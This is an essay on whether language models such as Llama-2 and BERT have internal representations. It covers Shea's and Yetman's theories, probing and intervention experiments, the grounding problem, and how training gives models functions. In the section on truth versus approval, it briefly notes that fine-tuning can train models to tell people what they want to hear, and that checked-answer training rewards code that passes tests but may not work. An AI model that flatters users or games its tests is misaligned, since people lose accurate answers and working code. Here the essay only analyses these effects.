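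It may help to separate the choice of question from the answer. We can ask why frogs have a reflex that feeds them or how the retina picks out its targets, and each question has an objective answer. Shea needs a reason to let the question about feeding determine what the cell represents. His reason, which also underlies his definition of tasks, is that robustness and a stabilising history tend to go together in nature. That is a good reason to use the concept, but Egan could accept it and still use a different gloss when she wants to explain something else.

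### When a language model's behaviour calls for representations

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether representation explains particular behaviours. The main alternative explanation is a *look-up table*, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. If a language model does well on inputs unlike any it has stored, a look-up table is a poor explanation.

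Yetman discusses an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired the numerical codes for colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they changed all the pairings systematically, so that the model was unlikely to have seen them but the colours kept the same relations to each other, it scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13 per cent. Memorised pairings can't easily explain these results, so Yetman concludes that the model had probably learned a representation of how colours relate.

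Behaviour alone can't settle the matter, though. A driver who reaches a school by a new route might have a map, or might just turn right at every opportunity. Yetman therefore looks inside the model and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
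- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success because someone can reliably fail while using a good map. A person who always holds a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost predictably, but they still have a map. For similar reasons, Yetman doesn't require that a state be able to misrepresent.

What counts as robust depends partly on what we are trying to explain. The language model BERT learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether the second contains only words from the first. This shortcut works on many standard tests and fails on tests designed to expose it. BERT is robust if we want to explain its scores on the standard tests, but not if we want to know whether it understands language. Yetman accepts this and says that all explanations depend on context in the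 same way. Yetman's account is still less flexible than Harding's, which ties each representation to a single task that the researcher specifies. For Yetman, a representation of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city.

Yetman leaves open what the contents are. A translation program that has never seen "kitty" might translate it as *chaton*, French for "kitten", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. Yetman counts the stored letter pairs as representations of features of the input. So even if Llama-2 met all four conditions for some feature of text, we would not know whether it represents anything about cities.

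### The whole model as a representation

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum. People use such models to draw conclusions about something else, which philosophers call the target.

Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine a model's target, which allows for both inaccurate models and misuse. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, so a model's target isn't simply whatever it resembles. Users don't decide the target either, because a tourist who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it.

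Developers set these norms when they filter a language model's training text and fine-tune the model. Ruyant therefore argues that the model's target is a class of appropriate text. When someone talks to a chatbot, the model helps them imagine how an appropriate conversation would go. The imagined text can become real, for example when the person sends it as an email.

Ruyant argues in part that tokens can't represent things in the world because many of them are only pieces of words. Some models, for example, split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". This isn't convincing, because the word "Paris" refers to the city even though its letters don't stand for parts of it. Ruyant also argues from the fact that the models train on text, which raises a larger question than how the text is split into tokens.

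Even if Ruyant is right about the target, internal states could represent other things. Ruyant accepts evidence that parts of BERT mirror the grammar of sentences but says that people don't ordinarily use language models for this. That concerns how people use the whole model, whereas Shea and Yetman are interested in how the model uses its own states. A state inside Llama-2 could therefore represent latitude while the model as a whole represented a class of text.

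### How the views come apart

We can compare these views by keeping Llama-2's weights the same and changing something else. If researchers stopped asking how it ranks cities and started asking how it processes names, Egan would let them redescribe a latitude state as a state about words. For Shea, the state's content would stay the same. If Meta changed what the model was for, the target in Ruyant's account could change, but any content that came from training would not. If the same weights had come about by chance, the states would have no content yet on Shea's view, but they could already meet Yetman's conditions, which don't depend on the model's history.

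Experiments can test some of these differences. If Yetman is right that the model has a representation of latitude, altering the state should change the model's answers to many kinds of question about latitude, in ways that fit the alteration. If Shea's conditions hold, making the state match true latitudes more closely should usually help the model do what training shaped it to do. Rupert's approach requires only that the state's history help predict the answers, whether or not they improve. Ruyant's account makes no prediction about any particular state. It implies that a false answer about Paris doesn't misrepresent Paris, but that the model misrepresents its target if it produces text that its makers' norms exclude.

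Egan could accept any of these results, since they would all become part of the theory that she then glosses. If she and Shea agreed that a state correlates with latitude and that the correlation explains how Llama-2 ranks cities, it would make little practical difference whether they called the correlation the state's content or the basis for a gloss. The difference between their views would matter more if the state tracked latitude well enough to explain the rankings but tracked word patterns even better. Egan could then call the state accurate in one explanation and mistaken in another. Shea would want to know which correlation explains how the model performs its task, which depends on what the later layers do with the state.

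## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Researchers have to intervene on Llama-2 to find out whether its later layers respond to the latitude information that a probe finds. The outcome matters to Shea and Yetman because a state that later layers don't respond to can't help explain what the network does.

### Harding's two conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into a procedure for testing language models. She starts from conditions that many philosophers accept, including these two:

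- **Information.** A pattern of activations carries information about a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a task.

A third condition is that the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

For Harding, activations meet the first condition if a probe's average error on new inputs falls below some threshold. She argues that this low error also shows that the correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense, because a correlation that holds for a single reason should extend to new cases. But low error on new inputs doesn't seem to establish that there is a single reason. A probe trained on both bad meat and poisonous leaves would do well on new samples of each, even though green indicates danger for unrelated reasons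 in the two cases.

The second condition requires an experiment. Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". To test whether it relies on information about number, a researcher should change the activations in a way that does two things:

1. It makes every plausible probe for number less certain.
2. It leaves the answers of probes for other properties roughly as they were.

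Harding refers to every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so the probes stand in for the different ways they might do so. The second requirement guards against false positives, since an intervention on number might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject, and that could make the model choose the wrong verb. No experiment can check every other property, so researchers have to choose the ones most likely to matter.

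The output must also get worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing information about grammatical number should bring both closer to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets what sounds like a stricter requirement, that later operations must be sensitive to what a state is about and not merely to its position in a space of statistical patterns. But later layers receive only numbers, so no experiment could show that they respond to content directly. Harding's requirement that the output change in the expected way is probably the closest thing researchers can test.

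Harding and Shea also mean different things by "task". For Harding, a task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and the researcher chooses both. For Shea, a network has a task only if training, or some other suitable history or design, gave it one. Harding's definition lets researchers run her test without first deciding what a language model's tasks are. That is hard to decide because pre-training and fine-tuning reward different things, and it is unclear whether a model acquires a new task when it follows examples in a prompt. But her test shows only that a state represents something relative to the chosen task. Someone who accepts Shea's theory must also show that the network acquired that task.

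### Removing singular and plural from BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind on BERT, a model trained to fill in words hidden from a text. They gave it Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the form that agreed with the subject.

They first trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural. The probe's weights $\theta$ define a direction in activation space, and the researchers subtracted the part of the activations $h$ that lies along it:

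$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\theta = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. One subtraction is rarely enough, because a probe may still find the number in other directions. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction, and repeated the process until no linear probe could succeed. For nouns, this removed between 17 and 70 of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

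They did this separately at the positions of the subject noun and the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost in choosing the verb form.

| Layer | Number removed at the noun | Number removed at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing the same number of random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. As Millière and Buckner conclude, this is strong evidence that BERT uses the information. The experiment also shows that the middle layers pass the grammatical number from the noun to the verb, after which changing the noun's activations makes no difference. But a probe can still read the number from the noun almost perfectly in the last layers. So a probe can decode the same property of the same word both in layers where BERT uses it for this task and in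 layers where it doesn't.

A probe can also succeed by finding directions that the network doesn't rely on. Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it could detect grammatical number in both. But removing the probe's directions at the masked verb had little effect on BERT's predictions. BERT relied on different directions for nouns and for verbs, and removing the noun directions from verbs, or the verb directions from nouns, did not hurt its performance.

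On Shea's theory, these results make number a good candidate for what the states represent. Training rewarded BERT for predicting hidden verbs, so agreement is plausibly among its task functions, and information about number helps explain how it succeeds. Grammatical number is also a better candidate on this theory than the number of objects. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair, so a correlation between the states and the number of objects would explain agreement only because the number of objects correlates with grammatical number.

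### When decodable information does nothing

Two studies from 2020 made researchers more cautious about concluding that a network uses what a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had a singular subject, so telling singular from plural could not help with the task. A probe could still tell the two apart in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 78.8 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing.

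Much of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When they started with random lists instead, probes for grammatical number and tense did much worse, though still better than chance. A network can therefore carry information that it inherited or picked up by accident.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed several properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. They removed directions by the same method that Lasri and colleagues later adopted. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time. All figures below are percentages.

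| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases begin | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases begin, but BERT did just as well without this information. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so part of speech did matter. Removing information about grammatical relations did the most damage, but this is the weakest evidence of use, because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

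The finding that removing phrase boundaries has no effect is also limited to one layer and one task. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which made the task easy. When the researchers hid those words, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use phrase boundaries and that the last layer no longer needs them.

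Harding notes that removing directions until every linear probe fails sometimes leaves a property that a non-linear probe can still recover, so the network might still use it. The method can also remove too much, since a direction that carries number may carry other information. She suggests adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe for number becomes uncertain, while penalizing any change in the outputs of probes for other properties.

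### Swapping states and adding directions

Another method is to swap activations between two inputs. A researcher runs the network on "The boy" and on "The boys", then copies a layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the network now prefers a plural verb, later layers respond to a difference between the two inputs that the copied layer carries. A swap uses activations that the network produces for some input. It can also show that a state pushes the output towards a particular answer, whereas removal can show only that performance gets worse.

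The method works best with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and these are hard to find for most properties. Harding adds that interpreting a swap requires assuming that the copied state is correct. If the network had mistaken "boys" for a singular noun, copying its state would not show what a correct representation of a plural does.

Zhang and McCoy avoided copying a state by building one from a formula. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), they trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. One half of each network turned the sequence into a single list of activations, and the other half produced the output from that list. They then approximated the list as follows:

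$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{6} f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here the list $f_i$ represents the number in position $i$, and the list $r_i$ represents the position itself. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. These products are added across positions, $\mathrm{vec}$ arranges the totals in one long list, and $W$ and $b$ convert that list into activations.

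When the researchers replaced the real activations with those from the formula, the networks gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time, averaged over six combinations of network and task. This is unusually good evidence that the networks use what the formula describes, because the replacement activations contained nothing else. An ordinary swap copies everything in a state, including information the researcher hasn't thought of. The formula accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in the real activations, and leaving out the rest made almost no difference to the output.

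The evidence for large language models is less direct. In three models with 8 to 20 billion weights, the same kind of formula accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in activations at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". This shows how the models arrange the information, but not that they use it. But Zhang and McCoy report that interventions built from their formula work about as well as the standard versions.

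A third method is to add a direction $v$ to the activations, with a number $\alpha$ that controls the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers have used this method to change the moves a network predicts in the board game Othello. The best-known example of a related method comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues used a second network to split the model's activations into parts called learned features. One feature was active when text or images referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said that it was the bridge, whereas before it had answered that it had no physical form.

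Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, infer that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits", but the experiment shows only that later layers respond to the feature at a strength it never normally reaches. To test whether the model ordinarily relies on the feature, researchers could remove it and check whether answers about the bridge get worse while answers about other landmarks do not.

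### How an intervention can mislead

The bridge experiment is an extreme case of a common problem. Harding warns that an intervention can push activations far from their usual values and make the network behave strangely, and that the effect can grow with each later layer. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size, or by looking at its effect on the next few layers instead of only on the final output.

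An intervention can also change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 2 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, but no later part of the network responds to it. The second is 0 for every input, but an intervention that raised it would make the network produce a plural verb. Neither unit normally helps the network choose verbs, so another part of the network must do so.

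Now a researcher tests the direction that gives both units equal weight. The activations for a plural noun are $(2, 0)$, and the part that lies along this direction is $(1, 1)$. The activations for a singular noun are $(0, 0)$. Swapping the plural part into the singular run changes the activations like this:

$$(0, 0) \rightarrow (1, 1)$$

The second unit is now active for the first time, and the network produces a plural verb. The intervention caused this by letting unused information activate a normally inactive pathway, so the direction only appears to carry number to the verb. Swapping either unit alone would show this, because the verb would stay the same.

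Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions" of this sort in 2024. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists these illusions among the known risks of intervention methods, but notes that other researchers have answered some of the criticisms.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a state does nothing because removing it has no effect. The network may have a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, either of which would have been enough. He points out that researchers can rerun a network on the same input and remove each possible cause in turn. But removing them one at a time would also have no effect if neither mattered, so researchers also need to remove both together.

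### Matching a network to an algorithm

Showing that a network uses a property doesn't explain how it performs the whole task. Shea's theory requires more, because it assigns content to components by their role in an algorithm. Researchers test claims about a network's algorithm with *causal abstraction*. They map the network's states to the steps of an algorithm and check whether changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step.

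For example, suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether two comparisons have the same result:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

A natural algorithm makes each comparison separately and then checks whether the results agree.

| Input | Are the first two equal? | Are the last two equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| First input, with the first comparison taken from the second | no | no | yes |

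Researchers can test whether the network carries out this algorithm by copying the part of its activations thought to hold the first comparison from the second run into the first. If it does, its answer should change to "yes". This is a demanding test because the answer to each input on its own is "no". Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

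Researchers first have to decide which part of the activations holds the comparison. They could look for a group of single units, or for a group of directions, which requires a linear mapping. They could also use a non-linear mapping, which can pick out much more complicated patterns.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if there is no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.

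Roughly, the result holds because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set activations that make the network give that answer. Similarly, a large probe might compute the property it is meant to detect, even if the network does not.

Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice with Pythia language models. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana", and compared the models with an algorithm whose one intermediate step identifies the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, even models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of the test swaps, although they could not do the task. With a linear mapping, the largest model came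 close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

This result is awkward for any theory on which content requires an algorithm. If every network carried out every algorithm, the requirement would exclude nothing, and a researcher could give a state almost any role. Newman raised the same kind of objection about structure, and Shea can answer this one in a similar way. A network carries out an algorithm only if its own processing goes through the steps, and a mapping that does the calculation doesn't show that the network does it. Shea's theory also assigns no task to a network with random weights, unless a designer gave it one.

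The reply saves the theory, but researchers still have no agreed test for which mappings are simple enough to reveal the network's steps without adding any. Restricting mappings to linear ones is reasonable, since units take weighted sums of their inputs, and it gave sensible results for Pythia. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some properties non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. They also cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can match the same network. Shea would then choose the algorithm that explains the most, as he does with ALCOVE, but this is much harder when nobody knows the steps in advance.

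### Which parts are the vehicles?

When researchers choose a mapping, they also choose a vehicle, and this affects whether they can tell that a network uses a property. The main candidate vehicles are single units, directions, learned features and whole regions of activation space.

Work from late 2026 by Cammarata and by researchers at Anthropic has strengthened the case for treating single units as vehicles of representation. There is good reason for units to matter, since the function that turns a unit's sum into its activation applies to each unit separately. Units are also easier to test, because a researcher who examines them one at a time can't accidentally combine an unused unit with a dormant one. But a unit with a single role may be only part of a vehicle, because a network may spread one property over many units.

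Directions make more sense for the activations that a transformer passes from layer to layer, because later layers take weighted sums of them. A learned feature usually corresponds to a direction too, but it comes from a second network, so researchers have to show that the original network responds to it.

Regions of activation space are plausible vehicles of representation in networks that sort things into categories. In Churchland's example of a network that classifies faces, many different activation patterns fall on the same side of a border and lead to the same answer. If later processing treats these patterns alike, the region is a better candidate for the vehicle than any exact pattern within it.

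Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers have several kinds of vehicle, in different formats, and that we should identify them by the operations the network performs. Some vehicles have no useful structure. The numbers that identify tokens often have none, since tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. Directions can carry content about features. Mallory argues that relations between activations can also carry content because of attention, the part of the transformer that controls how much information passes from one token to another.

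For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score from their activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, using two sets of fixed weights:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j)$$

A higher score means more information passes from token $j$ to token $i$. The network's later processing therefore depends on a relation between two states, as Shea requires for a structural correspondence to be exploitable. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress a text into a single list of activations and have no such operation for comparing parts of the text.

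Llama-2 could therefore compare two cities by their positions along the latitude direction. But an attention head could equally compare how formal two words are, or whether they often occur together. To show that a head compares latitudes, researchers would have to change one city's latitude without changing those other properties, and check that the head's score and the model's answer change as expected for the new latitude.

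## Can training on text produce content about the world?

Even if experiments showed that Llama-2 compares cities by their positions along the latitude direction, its states might still be about only words. The base model learned only from text, and takes in and produces only text, so it is unclear how its states could be about Paris rather than just the word "Paris".

### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. When the islander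 mentions coconuts, the octopus sends a sensible reply, although it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

Bender and Koller expected the islander to find the octopus out eventually, for instance by asking it how to build a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a version in which the islanders never notice the change. In this version, the octopus's messages are supposed to lack any meaning of their own, however good they are.

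The problem is older than language models. In 1990, Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the *vector grounding problem*. The problem is to explain how lists of numbers can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them.

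The octopus story doesn't settle this question. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent, because the story leaves out most of the facts that theories of representation depend on, including the octopus's internal states and how they came about. They add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see.

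In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that language models are limited in what they can represent because they perform only linguistic tasks. A chatbot whose job is to decide how urgently patients need care may have the function of detecting what is wrong with them, which isn't a fact about text. A model that only predicts the next token has no function like this.

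Shea's theory seems to support Butlin. The frog's cell doesn't represent the pattern of light on the retina, because its correlation with that pattern explains only indirectly how the frog catches prey. The same reasoning suggests that a text predictor's states represent words rather than the world. A state's correlation with word patterns directly explains how the model predicts words. Its correlation with latitude seems to explain this only if we add that what people write about cities usually reflects their real locations.

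### How text carries information about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that training on text can connect a model's states to the world. They first distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". Harnad's own solution was to link symbols to sensory representations, but they argue that this only connects one internal state to another. What matters is *referential grounding*, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for it:

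- The system's states have suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world.
- A history of selection has given the states the function of carrying this information.

Text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. Even the order of words often reflects the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as connected to uranium in the same way, through other people. Relying on people for this connection is different from relying on them to interpret the model's states.

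Williams points out that people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, long gone or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that there is a coconut near the writer. This would matter if a state were supposed to represent that a coconut is present, but it matters much less for lasting facts such as the latitude of Paris, which is the same wherever the writer is. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe shows that Llama-2's states carry information about latitude. But almost any state carries information about many things, so most of the disagreement is about the second condition.

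### Two ways to get a function that involves the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's *proximate* function. They argue that training can also give it *ultimate* functions, which are goals it achieves by predicting tokens. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, which often works like this:

1. Developers choose prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer.
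2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
3. People rank the answers by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness.
4. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
5. Further training adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

If the raters prefer true answers, states that carry information about the facts help the model earn rewards, and training keeps them for that reason. Carrying that information therefore becomes their function, and they misrepresent when they don't match the facts. The states can represent the facts even if the model isn't very accurate, just as the states of prey animals can represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there.

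The second argument, which they make more tentatively, is that prediction alone can sometimes have the same effect. Suppose the training text compares the latitudes of 1,000 cities, two at a time. The number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

A model could store an answer for every pair, or store 1,000 latitudes and compare them. Storing latitudes takes far less space and also works for pairs that the text never mentions. Training a network with a limited number of weights should therefore favour states that track the facts behind the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains. Their clearest case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

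However, the latitudes that help most with prediction are the ones writers assume, which may be wrong. If everyone who writes about a town places it too far north, a model that does the same will predict their sentences better. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. A base model that perfectly matched people's beliefs about geography would be more successful than one that matched the geography itself. The argument from efficiency works best where the text can't easily differ from the facts, as in a record of legal moves in a game.

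Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary task. For instance, a prompt might pair colour names with numerical codes and then ask for the code of another colour, a question with a right answer. They cite evidence that models process such examples in a way that resembles training. But the model gets no feedback on its own attempts and its weights don't change, so it is hard to count this as the kind of learning that, on Shea's theory, gives a system functions.

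### If Poland moved its capital

Williams has an example that shows why it matters which task a model has. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, the news doesn't spread widely, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that nobody has retrained does the same. Whether its answer is a success depends on the task:

| Task | Before the move | After the move, while people still write "Warsaw" | Once people write "Kraków" |
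|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital | success | failure | failure |
| Predicting what people write | success | success | failure |

Williams uses training history to decide which row applies. Pre-training compares the model's prediction with the next token in a text, so it would not penalise a likely but false continuation. The base model's task is therefore to predict probable text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success in the middle column. Fine-tuning can reward answers for being true, so a fine-tuned model that gives the same answer may have failed.

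This affects how researchers should score their experiments. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations towards or away from cities' true coordinates and measured how often the models named the right country. Neither model had this kind of fine-tuning, so Williams argues that the researchers should instead have measured how probable the answer was as text.

### Predicting text by way of facts

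Even if a base model's only task is to predict text, some of its states could represent facts about the world. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first work out a country's real capital and then adjust its answer to fit the writer's ignorance. The first step would involve a state about the country's capital, even though the output would be false.

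Shea's theory allows that training on text could produce content about the world. On his theory, the hidden units of the neural network ALCOVE represent individual objects, even though the network's task is only to choose a box. A language model could likewise identify a fact as a step towards choosing a word.

This also weakens the argument that a state's correlation with latitude plays only a mediated role. If the model had learned how different writers turn facts into words, the link between latitudes and text would be part of its algorithm, and we wouldn't have to add it from outside. One sign of this would be a single latitude state that led to different words depending on whether the writer was a geographer or a confused tourist.

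Butlin's premise that language models perform only linguistic tasks doesn't establish that all their states are about language. Having a task that concerns the world doesn't establish that a model's states are about the world either, because a model fine-tuned to give true answers could succeed entirely by using statistics about words. To find out what the states represent, researchers have to examine the steps between the model's input and its output.

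### Is gradient descent learning with feedback?

All of this assumes that training a network can give it functions, as learning does for an animal. The usual training method is *gradient descent*, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For next-token prediction with the standard loss, the pressure on the score $z_k$ that the model gives to token $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

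Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gave the token, and $y_k$ is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the next token is "Warsaw". If the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the result is −0.4, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. If the model gave it 0.99, the result is only −0.01, and this example hardly changes the weights.

So training largely preserves dispositions that produce the right output and changes those that don't. This fits Shea's description of learning with feedback.

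Mutations in evolution are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't matter, because both processes create a clear difference between succeeding and failing at a goal. They seem right, and the randomness of mutations matters even less for Shea's theory, because he already accepts learning as a source of functions, and an animal's learning needn't begin with random changes either.

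It is less clear what the model learns to do, because its weights depend on the training text even when that text is wrong. If someone replaced "Warsaw" with "Kraków" throughout the text while Warsaw remained Poland's capital, the model would learn to write "Kraków". If the capital moved but the text stayed the same, the model would learn to write "Warsaw".

### Truth or approval?

Fine-tuning depends on people's beliefs in much the same way, even though it seems to avoid this problem by rewarding truth. Raters who wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". In their 2024 version, Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage as training models "to tell people what they want to hear". The reward model adds another step, since it learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, whether or not those answers are true.

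To explain why raters approved of a model's answers, we have to say what those answers had in common. Sometimes they were true and the raters had checked them. In other cases, they may have sounded confident or agreed with the user. Saying only that the model's task is to win approval leaves this out, and comes close to restating that training rewarded those answers. It would be like saying that the frog's cell represents *something that promotes reproduction*.

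Fine-tuning therefore probably gives a model several tasks. Truth helps explain which dispositions survive when raters can recognise it, but sounding right may be a better explanation when they can't.

A few mistaken rewards needn't change what a model is trained to do, just as frogs wouldn't acquire the function of catching pellets because a few of their ancestors swallowed some. Suppose a model uses the same process to name the capital of every country, and raters rewarded the true answer for nearly all of them. If it answers "Sydney" for Australia, that is an error even if the raters rewarded it, because the process persisted through training by producing true answers. If the model had instead memorised a separate answer for Australia, only the raters' mistake would explain that answer, and it would be harder to say the model had failed at anything it was trained to do.

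The same reasoning gives some support to the view that pre-training can produce functions involving the world. "Warsaw" comes next so often in the training text partly because Warsaw is the capital of Poland. But people also write novels, jokes and lies, and pre-training rewards a model just as much for predicting those, whereas raters have at least been told to prefer honest answers. The two stages of training therefore appear to differ in degree, and Williams seems to distinguish them too sharply.

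Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to giving fine-tuning such a special role. If a base model were already so good that fine-tuning left its weights unchanged, the original and fine-tuned models would be identical, but only the fine-tuned one would count as having content about the world. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since people copy models all the time.

Shea already accepts that identical systems can differ in content because of their histories, as with the toy that an earthquake assembles. An ordinary copy of a model also inherits the original's history. The objection still has some force, because no experiment on the two models could reveal their difference in content. It is weaker if pre-training also gives some states content about the world, because the models would then differ less.

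Søgaard thinks content has more than one source. A model's concepts of colours might get their content from how they relate to one another, while a name might refer to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first named that person. On this view, even a base model, which has not been rewarded for telling the truth, could refer to Paris.

### Design, checked answers and real actions

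Shea also allows a system to get a task from its designers. The developers of a chatbot usually want it to give true answers, so that could be its task even if the raters rewarded something else. "Sydney" would then be a mistake however the model had learned to say it. But the task then depends on what the developers want, when the aim was to find content that didn't depend on anyone's interpretation. We also learn little about what particular states represent, since developers can want true answers without knowing how the model will produce them.

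Training on answers that a program can check, which is now widely used for mathematics and programming, depends less on people's opinions. When a computer runs a model's code, the result depends on what the code does, not on whether a rater finds it convincing. This gives a better reason to think that some of the model's states represent what programs do. However, the reward goes to code that passes the tests, and that code may not work.

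Automatic checking helps less with geography. A program that checks an answer about Paris normally compares it with an answer a person wrote. If the person's answer is wrong, training will reward the mistake, as it would with a misinformed rater.

Training on real actions can connect a model to more of the world than training on text alone. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, movements and information about the position of the robot's body. They argue that training keeps some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world.

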